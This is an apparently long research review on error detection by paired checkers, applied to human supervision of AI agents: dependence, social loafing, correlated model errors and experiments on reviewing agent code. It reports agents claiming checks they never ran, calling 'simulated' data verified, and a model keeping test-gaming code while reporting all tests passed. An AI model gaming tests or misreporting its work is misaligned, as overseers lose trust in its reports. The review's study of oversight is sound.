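Dependence between checkers is the degree to which a second checker tends to miss what the first one missed. The best-known way to estimate it comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst estimates N, the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working independently, then chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. The last two columns of the table assume that each checker alone misses 10% of errors.

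| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first one missed | Value when N = 0.1 | Share of errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

When dependence is high, a more careful second checker hardly helps. If the second person missed only 1% of errors when working independently, the pair would still miss about 5.1%. Keeping the original second checker but reducing dependence from high to low would cut the pair's misses to 1.5%. The formulas rest on expert judgment, so they are better for comparisons like this one than for predicting exact rates.

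Dependence between checks can also determine whether a second one is worth its cost. In the earlier billing example, where 2% of the agent's changes were faulty, a $30 review caught 60% of errors and prevented an average loss of $120. A second $30 review would prevent another $48 in losses if it were independent of the first, but only $24 if it were highly dependent.

### Why checkers miss the same errors

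Two checkers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 90% of errors are easy and each checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 91% of those. Each checker misses 10% overall, as in the table. But together they miss 8.3%, because almost all of their misses are the same hard errors. Engineers have a similar problem when they build two versions of a program so that one can back up the other. Experiments have shown that engineers can't assume separately developed versions will fail independently.

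Shared information and shared training have the same effect. Two pilots who read the same faulty altimeter will agree on the wrong altitude, and two who learned from the same instructor that a warning is usually false may both ignore a real one. Putting the checkers in separate rooms doesn't remove either cause.

A second checker may also add little because the checkers know about each other. A nurse may defer to a doctor who has already calculated a dose. People may also put in less effort because they expect someone else to look, which psychologists call social loafing. Loafing lowers each person's detection rate, so it can make a pair worse at catching errors even if the two don't tend to miss the same ones.

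### Two people watching the same automation

The earlier finding that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding automation bias comes from *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000). Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Forty-eight pairs of students and 48 students working alone used the same simulator and automated aid as the 80 students described earlier. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to report and followed 3.25 of its 6 wrong instructions. If one person misses 1.85 of 6 events, two people working independently should both miss only about 0.6.

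In a 2001 companion study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, automation bias also persisted among pilots flying a NASA simulator in pairs. This is weaker evidence about the value of a second person because no pilots in the study flew alone, so any comparison with solo pilots relies on earlier experiments.

Neither study measured how often people checked the automation, so neither could show whether pairs were loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) did measure this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Thirty-six people did three tasks in a simulated chemical plant. One was to check an automated system's diagnoses by opening the readings behind them. Half believed they shared this task with a partner at the next workstation, and the researchers told them that only the pair's joint performance would count.

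Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner fully checked 85 each. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than people working alone. People with partners also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

The averages suggest that loafing rather than overlap caused most of the loss. If both partners had checked independently and as often as people working alone, a pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Independent partners checking at the lower rate seen in real pairs would have covered about 119, so the real pairs overlapped no more than chance would predict. Because the automation never failed in this experiment, the results show how often people checked but not how many errors they would have caught.

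In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) added failures to a similar task across two experiments. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. A 25% loss can cancel the benefit of a second person when individuals are already good at the task. For example, if one person alone finds 90% of failures, a 25% loss means each partner finds 67.5%, and together they find 89% if their misses are independent.

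Some pairs in these experiments expected individual feedback afterward. They checked about as often as people working alone, found about as many failures each, and did better as a pair. This suggests that people in the other pairs had checked less because nobody would know what each of them had done.

Loafing may also get worse as crews grow. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2004 calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumed that each added person made everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

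### Checking after a machine

The second checker often works after the first and can see what the first one found. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied this in *Lean back or lean in?*, with a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The other half received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. Every defect was marked in the first three-quarters of the session, but 5 of the last 24 were not.

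People working alone found 4.2 of those 5 defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on each image, so measuring time alone would not have revealed the difference. They also uncovered about the same area of each image and reported similar effort. The people who worked after the robot probably looked at the missed defects without registering them.

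People missed 15% of these defects when working alone and 34% when working after the robot. For a checker who misses 15% alone, THERP's formulas give a miss rate of about 27% under moderate dependence and 58% under high dependence, so the observed 34% falls between the two.

Social loafing is one possible explanation, and the rarity of unmarked defects is another. People working alone had found defects throughout the session, while those working after the robot had seen no unmarked ones for three-quarters of it. The earlier evidence on rare signals shows that people miss more of what they seldom find, even without a partner. A reliable first checker makes the remaining errors rare, so the second checker can become less effective without trusting the first too much.

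Together, the person and the robot still found 98% of the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96, and the person found about 3 of the other 5. The person added less than they could have as a second checker, but the pair found far more of the defects than people working alone, who found about 80%.

### When a second person does help

Results from visual search are more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search noisy images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E among similar Fs. The first experiment had 60 participants, and second inspectors did not see what the first had found. People working alone found 3.6 of every 9 targets, and pairs found 6.4, slightly more than the 5.8 expected from two people working independently.

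In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They searched faster than first inspectors (7.0 seconds per image compared with 8.9), but not significantly faster than people working alone. In the last quarter, when the marks stopped, pairs found 6.1 of the 9 targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining the results of two people who never worked together.

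One likely reason for the difference from the chemical plant is that people had only one task, so putting less effort into it would not have freed them to do anything else. The search was also hard, and each person missed more than half of the targets, which left plenty for a second person to find. However, pairs raised more false alarms than individuals, with 3.0 over the 320 images in the first experiment compared with 1.6.

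Hiding the first person's results may matter more when people are busy. In earlier experiments that Cymek describes, people inspected chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who couldn't see the first inspector's ratings put in as much effort as people working alone, but those who could see them put in much less. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

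Hospitals use both kinds of double-checking, and the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected in mammograms. Another found no difference, and in another the false alarms outweighed the additional cancers. One comparison found that detection was marginally better when the second radiologist did not see the first one's result, but false alarms were also slightly more common. These studies compared results without measuring effort, so they can't show whether anyone was loafing. Hospital staff interviewed about double-checking drug doses described feeling less responsible, skipping the check under time pressure and deferring to authority. This suggests that a check listed as independent may not be independent in practice.

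### AI as the second checker

An AI model reviewing another model's work need not get bored or defer to a senior colleague, but it may make the same mistakes because the two can share training data and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

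Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable. It also found that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

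These studies mostly measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, not whether they missed the same error in a review. The results apply most directly to a developer who gives two models the same problem and accepts the answer if they agree. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong answers, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If their errors are moderately dependent and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the figure is about 1.6%, four times as high.

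Dependence can also hide how many errors are left. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the numbers of errors that two reviewers found and divide by the number they both found. Suppose a program has 100 errors and each reviewer finds 80. Independent reviewers will find about 64 of the same errors, so the estimate is 80 × 80/64 = 100, which is correct. Highly dependent reviewers might find 72 of the same errors, and the estimate is then only 89. Together they have found 88, so the developer will conclude that about one error remains when there are really 12.

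A person who reads the code after an AI reviewer is in much the same position as the circuit-board inspectors. The reviewer's comments show where to look, and the errors that remain are rarer and probably harder to see. The circuit-board experiment used a physical robot, and it is still uncertain whether the effect is as large with software.

### Who caught the errors in an X-ray experiment

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, recorded how people and AI agents caught each other's errors during real scientific work. One scientist directed a team of agents in three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and produced charts. An AI model then went through all the messages and identified who introduced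 each error, who first caught it and who fixed it.

The scientist was the first to catch 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three sessions, and 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's. The table combines the errors of both kinds of agent.

| Who first caught an agent's error | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that introduced it | 43% | 29% | 45% |
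| Another agent | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| The scientist | 19% | 9% | 21% |
| Number of errors | 77 | 137 | 121 |

These figures leave out errors that nobody caught, so they are not detection rates. An agent may also have corrected an error before the scientist could see it. The second session was unusual because the lead agent had a smaller working memory, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs. With one scientist and an AI model doing the labeling, the exact percentages may not carry over to other teams.

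The agents caught many of each other's errors even though they mainly ran on the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that they had different information. For example, a specialist that had written a program could see that the lead agent had described it wrongly. The record can't show how many errors all the agents missed because they shared a model.

The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at the charts and asking whether the results made physical sense. In the third session, the agents were supposed to be able to measure points as little as 0.01 millimeters apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist noticed on a chart that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimeter grid, and a specialist found that the program wasn't applying the setting properly. Another agent checking the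 same setting would have confirmed it again. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong crystal structure, and that the analysis was reporting orientations where the data had no valid peak.

The scientist reported making only one fix in the three sessions and left the rest to the agents. The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the audit attributed to the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

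## Which crew practices carry over to AI agents

Many practices that help crews catch errors depend on seeing when a colleague is struggling. Supervisors can see much less of this in an AI agent, so most of these practices have to be adapted, and watching for tiredness doesn't work at all.

### What fatigue signals do for a crew

Pilots sit close enough to notice how the other is doing. One captain told Thomas and Petrilli that pilots can usually tell from body language whether the other pilot is following the flight. Another said that when a normally careful colleague makes one mistake and then a second, he concludes that the colleague is short of sleep, worried or unusually distracted.

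Signs of tiredness are useful because tiredness also causes errors. A pilot who is slow to answer the radio is probably also slow to scan the instruments, so a colleague who notices can check settings more carefully or take over some of the work before anything goes wrong. The signs also give the crew a reason to rest or turn down extra work. Eduardo Salas and other team researchers call watching colleagues in this way mutual performance monitoring. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the core functions of teamwork that are hard to build into teams of people and AI.

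When the other pilot's body language suggests a problem, captains often ask a question, such as where that pilot plans to slow down. The answer, or the lack of one, is better evidence than the body language.

Signs of tiredness alone are unreliable. Thomas and Petrilli recorded what captains believed but didn't test how often they were right, and worry can look much like lack of sleep. Even repeated slips are weak evidence. Suppose a rested pilot makes one noticeable slip per flight on average, a tired pilot makes two, and one pilot in ten is tired. A rested pilot will make two or more slips on about 26% of flights, and a tired one on about 59%. So when a colleague sees at least two slips, the chance that the pilot is tired is only about 20%. That is still enough to justify a question or an extra check, since either takes little effort.

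### What an agent shows instead

An agent writes fluently and works at a steady pace whether or not its work is correct. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents doing software engineering, computer tasks and scientific analysis. Human annotators marked where each run first went wrong. In 84% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct when viewed on its own.

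The agent's error rate still varies a good deal, partly with workload. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave three proprietary models the same tasks on quiet and busy simulated workdays. The models did something the team needed without being asked in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones. A person that overloaded would probably show signs of strain that a supervisor could notice.

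Recovery also depends on the kind of task. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents doing software tasks still solved 72% of them after a first mistake, because failing tests exposed errors they had overlooked. Agents doing computer tasks got less such feedback and solved only 19% after a first mistake. Agents also tended to make setup errors early in a run, such as assuming that a tool was installed when it wasn't, so the start of a job in an unfamiliar environment deserves extra attention.

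### The constant-hazard model

The best-studied influence is the length of the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of it, using results from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In the model, every minute of work carries the same risk of failure, so that

success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula follows if a task is a chain of small steps that must all succeed. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success.

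For an agent with a half-life of 27 hours, the chance of success on an 8-hour task is 0.5^(8/27), or about 81%. A supervisor who hands over one such task every working day can expect about one failure a week. The risk of failure is about 2.5% in each hour, so seven hours without a failure don't make the eighth any safer or riskier. For 99% reliability, the supervisor would have to keep tasks under about 24 minutes.

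Cutting the job into eight one-hour tasks helps if someone checks the work after each one. Without those checks, the split doesn't help, because all eight tasks still have to succeed. If the supervisor finds and repairs 60% of failures at the end of each hour, the risk of an unrepaired failure falls from 2.5% to 1% an hour, and the whole job succeeds about 92% of the time.

### Does the risk change during a run?

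Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the model:

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k for an agent with a half-life of 27 hours. The last row is an invented case of rising risk.

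| k | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 27-hour task | 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling risk) | 91% | 72% | 50% | 35% |
| 1 (constant risk) | 97% | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5 (rising risk) | 99.5% | 89% | 50% | 14% |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. These rates therefore don't give supervisors a reason to watch the start of a run most closely. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and 1% on the other half, and neither risk ever changes. It will succeed on about 63% of 10-hour tasks and 47% of 20-hour tasks. A single constant risk that gave 63% at 10 hours would give only 39% at 20 hours, so the risk seems to fall with time even though it is constant in every task.

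Zhao avoided this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, or twice as long if the risk is constant. For all five of the leading models in an older set of METR's data, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than they would if the risk were constant or falling, which suggests that it rises. In a newer set, the same was true of three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way. But in a broader comparison of ten leading models, Zhao found no clear sign of rising risk when using only tasks that people had been timed on.

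The method also assumes that each hour of a long task is as hard as each hour of a short one. If long tasks are harder per hour, the same pattern could appear without any change in risk during a run. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating, and fits the data about as well as the constant-risk model. The evidence for falling risk is weak, and the evidence for rising risk is suggestive at best, so a supervisor has no good reason to relax as a run goes on.

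### How one error leads to others

The step-by-step records show more clearly that one mistake is often followed by another. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For computer tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this increase may come from hard stretches of work, which would cause several errors in a row even if no error led to the next.

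An experiment can separate the two explanations. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as words came up one at a time. The researchers then rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. A long record with no errors also hurt accuracy, but larger models mostly overcame that problem and remained sensitive to errors. Errors in the record did not affect models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

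Many agents now use reasoning models, so they are probably less prone to copying their own bad habits, but they can still build on something false. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early faulty table or assumption as if it were correct and produce results that are consistent but wrong. For example, if an analyst's agent leaves out a filter at the start, it will count the wrong customers in every later chart, so the charts will agree with each other despite the error.

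Agents are poor at stopping an early mistake from leading to failure. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents that made a first mistake went on to solve the task in only about 30% of runs. When the mistake caused no visible problem, they caught it in about one run in seven. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from 19% of its wrong steps. Agents often already had the information they needed. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, there was evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only 7.

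A supervisor who confirms one error therefore has good reason to inspect the work around it. If a software agent's errors follow the pattern above, about 5% of its steps are wrong, but 43% of 28-step runs contain no errors, compared with only about 25% if the same number of errors were scattered at random. A supervisor who finds an error is therefore probably looking at one of the runs where errors cluster, and is in a similar position to a captain who sees a careful colleague make a mistake.

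### Substitute warning signs

A good warning sign appears more often in failed runs than in successful ones, and early enough for someone to act on it. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their figures can't show how often a sign would raise a false alarm.

*Run length.* The expected length of a task is the easiest sign to use because the supervisor knows it in advance. If an agent fails half of its 27-hour tasks and its risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, it is about seven times as likely to fail an 8-hour task as a 1-hour task. The actual length of a run is harder to interpret because a long run may be the result of errors as well as a cause. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Long runs are also harder to inspect. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), AI models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse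 at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

An agent that keeps trying the same thing has usually gone wrong already, so retries are a late sign of an error. Rahman and colleagues traced most repeated actions and rejected commands to an earlier error, often in the agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues found repeated steps in 33 of 95 failed runs. Even when a loop detector caught the repetition, the agents' new plans did not correct the error.

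*Stated confidence.* An agent that says it is unsure is worth checking, but one that sounds sure may still be wrong. In 14 of the 95 failed runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by asking for verification, and no other agent followed it up. Agents also claimed to have done checks they hadn't. In one run, the agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In about a quarter of the failed runs, the failure began with an invented fact, result or input. These findings don't measure how closely an agent's confidence tracks its accuracy, so supervisors shouldn't skip a check because an agent sounds confident.

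*Disagreement between repeated runs.* A supervisor can run the same task twice and investigate if the results differ. But agents tend to fail the same tasks every time, so both runs may fail. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks. It always fails 15 of them, and the other 5 come from a group of 10 that it fails half the time. A second run would then succeed on only two or three of those 20. Comparing the answers may reveal more errors than this, because two failed runs can give visibly different answers. Running a task twice also doubles its cost.

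*Departure from the plan.* In 43 of the 95 failed runs, an agent did something that didn't match its own stated reasoning, so comparing the two might have raised suspicion. But this comparison wouldn't catch errors in the plan itself, and the most common single mistake in the study by Rahman and colleagues was a strategy that could never have solved the task.

Another option is to have a second AI model read the record and look for the first mistake. The best of the six general-purpose models that Rahman and colleagues tested found it in only 27% of runs on software tasks and 32% on computer tasks. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, for the job. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 82% to 90% on one set of computer tasks, but by only two or three percentage points on software and science tasks.

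A colleague's tiredness warns of errors that haven't happened yet, and none of these signs does the same. Only the expected length and type of the task are known beforehand, and they are the same for every run of that task. The other signs mostly show that something may already have gone wrong.

### Will an agent speak up?

CRM training encourages junior crew members to challenge a captain. Wu and colleagues tested how well AI models do something similar in a study published in November 2026. They put 18 models into small simulated teams for 240 tasks, many taken from real records such as aviation accident reports. In each task, a scripted teammate caused a problem. They scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a low score meant a failure of teamwork.

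The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused dangerous shortcuts and reported misconduct in at least 93% of tests. Models with publicly available weights refused the shortcuts in 75% of tests. One group of tasks closely resembled the Portland accident, with a senior teammate absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approached. The leading models brought the team back on track in 67% to 94% of these tests, depending on the model.

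The leading models were much less firm when safety was not at stake. In negotiations with a teammate who threatened to walk out, they almost always asked what the teammate needed, but they reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of tests and usually accepted a slightly worse one. More reasoning made the models give in more often.

Across all 18 models, 45% of failures came after the model had recognized the problem. Among the leading models, the figure was 62%. In Sasou and Reason's terms for human crews, the models in these failures had detected the error and often pointed it out, but didn't get it corrected. But when a teammate needed help and hadn't asked for it, the models that failed had mostly never noticed the need. In a separate study, six models acted on the need in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed it.

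Six of the tasks came from earlier studies of human teams, so the models' results can be compared with people's. On three of the six, the models succeeded every time, which the people had not. The instructions and incentives differed, so this is only rough evidence.

These results are encouraging for cases where a supervisor gives a dangerous instruction, but less so for the agent's own errors. A model can object to someone else's shortcut because the problem is visible, but an agent usually doesn't detect its own silent errors and so can't report them. The tests also lasted only three to eight rounds of conversation, while many agents work for hours.

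### Practice by practice

The table shows how well the main CRM and TEM practices carry over to AI agents. The verdicts are judgments from the evidence so far, since few of these practices have been tested directly with agents.

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a colleague for fatigue | Fails | An agent shows no outward sign that rises and falls with its error rate |
| Resting when tired | Carries over changed | A pause does nothing for an agent, but a new session can remove earlier errors from its working record, along with useful information |
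| One pilot flies and the other monitors | Carries over changed | An agent often works too fast or too long to watch, so the supervisor has to choose when to look |
| Standard call-outs | Carries over changed | An agent can report each milestone, but a missing report says little about its attention |
| Challenge-and-response checklists | Carries over changed | An agent can claim a check it never made, so the answer has to include evidence, such as the test log |
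| Repeating a message back | Carries over changed | Repeating the words proves little, but a list of what the agent will and won't change can expose a misunderstanding |
| Speaking up | Carries over changed | Leading models object to dangerous requests but give way in ordinary disputes and rarely notice their own errors |
| Cross-checking by a colleague | Carries over changed | A second AI model may share the first one's errors |
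| Gates | Carries over | A check at a fixed point doesn't depend on any warning from the agent |
| Preparing for known threats | Carries over changed | The list of likely failures goes out of date when the model changes |
| Containing a problem before diagnosing it | Carries over | Stopping an agent is usually safe |
| Getting to know a colleague | Carries over changed | An agent's habits can change without notice |

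Gates and containment carry over most easily because they don't require the supervisor to judge the agent's condition. Checklists need the most care because an agent can do a check badly and still report it as done. Wang and colleagues found faulty verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs. In some, an agent approved an invented fact, and in others it checked the solution to the wrong task. A developer should therefore ask to see a test's output rather than accept the agent's statement that it passed.

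Handing work over to a fresh colleague also needs changes, because a better model does not always bring the fresh look that a new pilot does. In one group of the teammate tests, a model took over work in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one case, the earlier model had added a line of code only to pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

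Giving the new model a list of exactly what its predecessor had changed helped remove some kinds of cheating. Edited test files remained in 1 of 18 runs with the list, compared with 17 without it. But code written to pass one particular test remained in 16 of 24 runs with the list, compared with 22 without it. A developer who switches models should check the inherited work separately.

Crews that have flown together for a while make fewer deviations, and people can also become familiar with an AI teammate. Bowers and colleagues had 60 people play a search game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI system flew the other. Some first read a six-page description of the AI system, some practiced with it, and some did neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people find good strategies sooner. The readers adopted them fastest but became too cautious to score highly. Those who practiced took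 more risks and experimented more, but felt they understood the system less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining reading and practice.

The AI system in that game followed fixed rules, so what people learned about it stayed true. This is less certain for an agent that keeps a memory or receives a new model. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without an announcement, so test results can go out of date. A supervisor's impressions can too. Repeating a few familiar tasks after each update would show whether the agent still behaves as expected.

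### The supervisor tires and the agent doesn't

Two pilots on the same flight tire together and stop work when they land. An agent can work at the same rate day and night, while the person checking its work gets slower or less thorough. Suppose a developer finds 60% of an agent's errors in the morning and 45% late in the afternoon. If the agent makes 20 errors in each period, the developer misses 8 in the morning and 11 in the afternoon. The agent's work is no worse in the afternoon, so the developer has no outward reason to suspect a problem.

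Fatigue also affects what people choose to check. Late in the day, a developer with a queue of finished work may approve it too quickly or leave the difficult changes until last. In a cockpit, the other pilot might notice and offer to take over. Current agents are unlikely to do this reliably. In the teammate tests, the leading models passed only 45% of the tasks in which a colleague became upset and went quiet, and a tired supervisor who types "looks good" shows even fewer signs of a problem.

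## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

In 2026 several research groups tested how well people catch an AI agent's errors. Most chose tasks with known errors, so they could count the ones people missed. The experiments are small and short, but they apply more directly to AI agents than the evidence from cockpits and control rooms does. AI companies and researchers have also published data on how people supervise agents in everyday use.

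### Programmers checking an agent's code

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows in the most detail how people miss an agent's errors. Thirty-six people who knew Python, most at an intermediate level, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before submitting the function, they had to make sure it passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

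The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, contained a silent error once, and failed the checks once. When it failed, the participant saw a comment describing the problem. Code with a silent error violated a less obvious requirement or went wrong in an unusual case. In a billing task, for example, the function should have subtracted refunds from a member's balance but ignored them.

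Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks exposed, but they repaired the silent error in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The repair rate ranged from 75% in the billing task to 8% in the hardest one, depending on the error, so the averages reflect the six errors the researchers chose more than coding agents in general.

Programming skill helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people delegated work to AI agents made no detectable difference to how well they found the errors.

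### From checking to repair

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each of the 71 silent-error tasks went wrong, using the participants' messages, test runs and edits.

| Step | Tasks that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent error | 71 | |
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| The participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
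| The check produced evidence of the error | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognized the error | 30 | 86% |
| The participant repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more errors without following this path, which makes 28 in all.

Most of the failures, 29 of 43, occurred when participants chose what to check. In 23 of these tasks they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the other six they relied on the required checks alone.

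The billing task shows why a generic check helps so little. A sensible test with a canceled charge would have missed the error, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, since the balance should then be zero, but participants had to suspect refunds to think of that test.

In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the error but didn't realize what it meant. The circuit-board inspectors may have missed defects in a similar way.

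In the second round, participants went beyond the required checks about as often as before (91% of tasks, compared with 92%). But they found evidence of the error in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognized the error in 19 of the 20 cases where they had that evidence, up from 11 of 15. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. One participant who had failed a task said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Everyone got this feedback and had more practice by the second round, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

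### Confidence in wrong answers

The programmers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. Of the 43 silent errors they failed to repair, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the error and 4.12 when they hadn't, so the ratings were almost no help in judging whether the code was right. Seeing their results did not significantly lower the programmers' confidence.

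Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find an error.

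People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent error and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they repaired.

A larger experiment found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Some researchers hope developers can review assertions instead of the much longer code they describe. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally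 confident in both cases.

The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Counting these as hits and false alarms, respectively, gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3. They could only weakly tell correct assertions from wrong ones, and they leaned toward accepting assertions.

Small details can make an assertion wrong. In an example from Kaufman and Murali, a function looks for two numbers closer together than some limit, but its assertion skipped pairs of equal numbers, which are the closest possible. Ten programmers who thought aloud while judging assertions often compared them clause by clause with the function's description. Such an assertion can look right when checked this way because it mentions everything it should.

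Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. People judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, yet a poor explanation raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without one. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may make different errors.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence overall that a visible failure made participants more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Participants repaired about 40% of silent errors, whether the errors came before or after a visible failure in the same round.

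The timing may matter, however. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the error came immediately after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This would fit the research on complacency if a single success were enough to restore people's trust.

The evidence for this is thin, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and two more repairs would have tripled the figure to 27%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they also examined many other measures, and a few differences of this size can arise by chance. They describe the result as suggestive, and it would be risky to base a schedule of checks on it.

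### Reviewing an agent's work on the web

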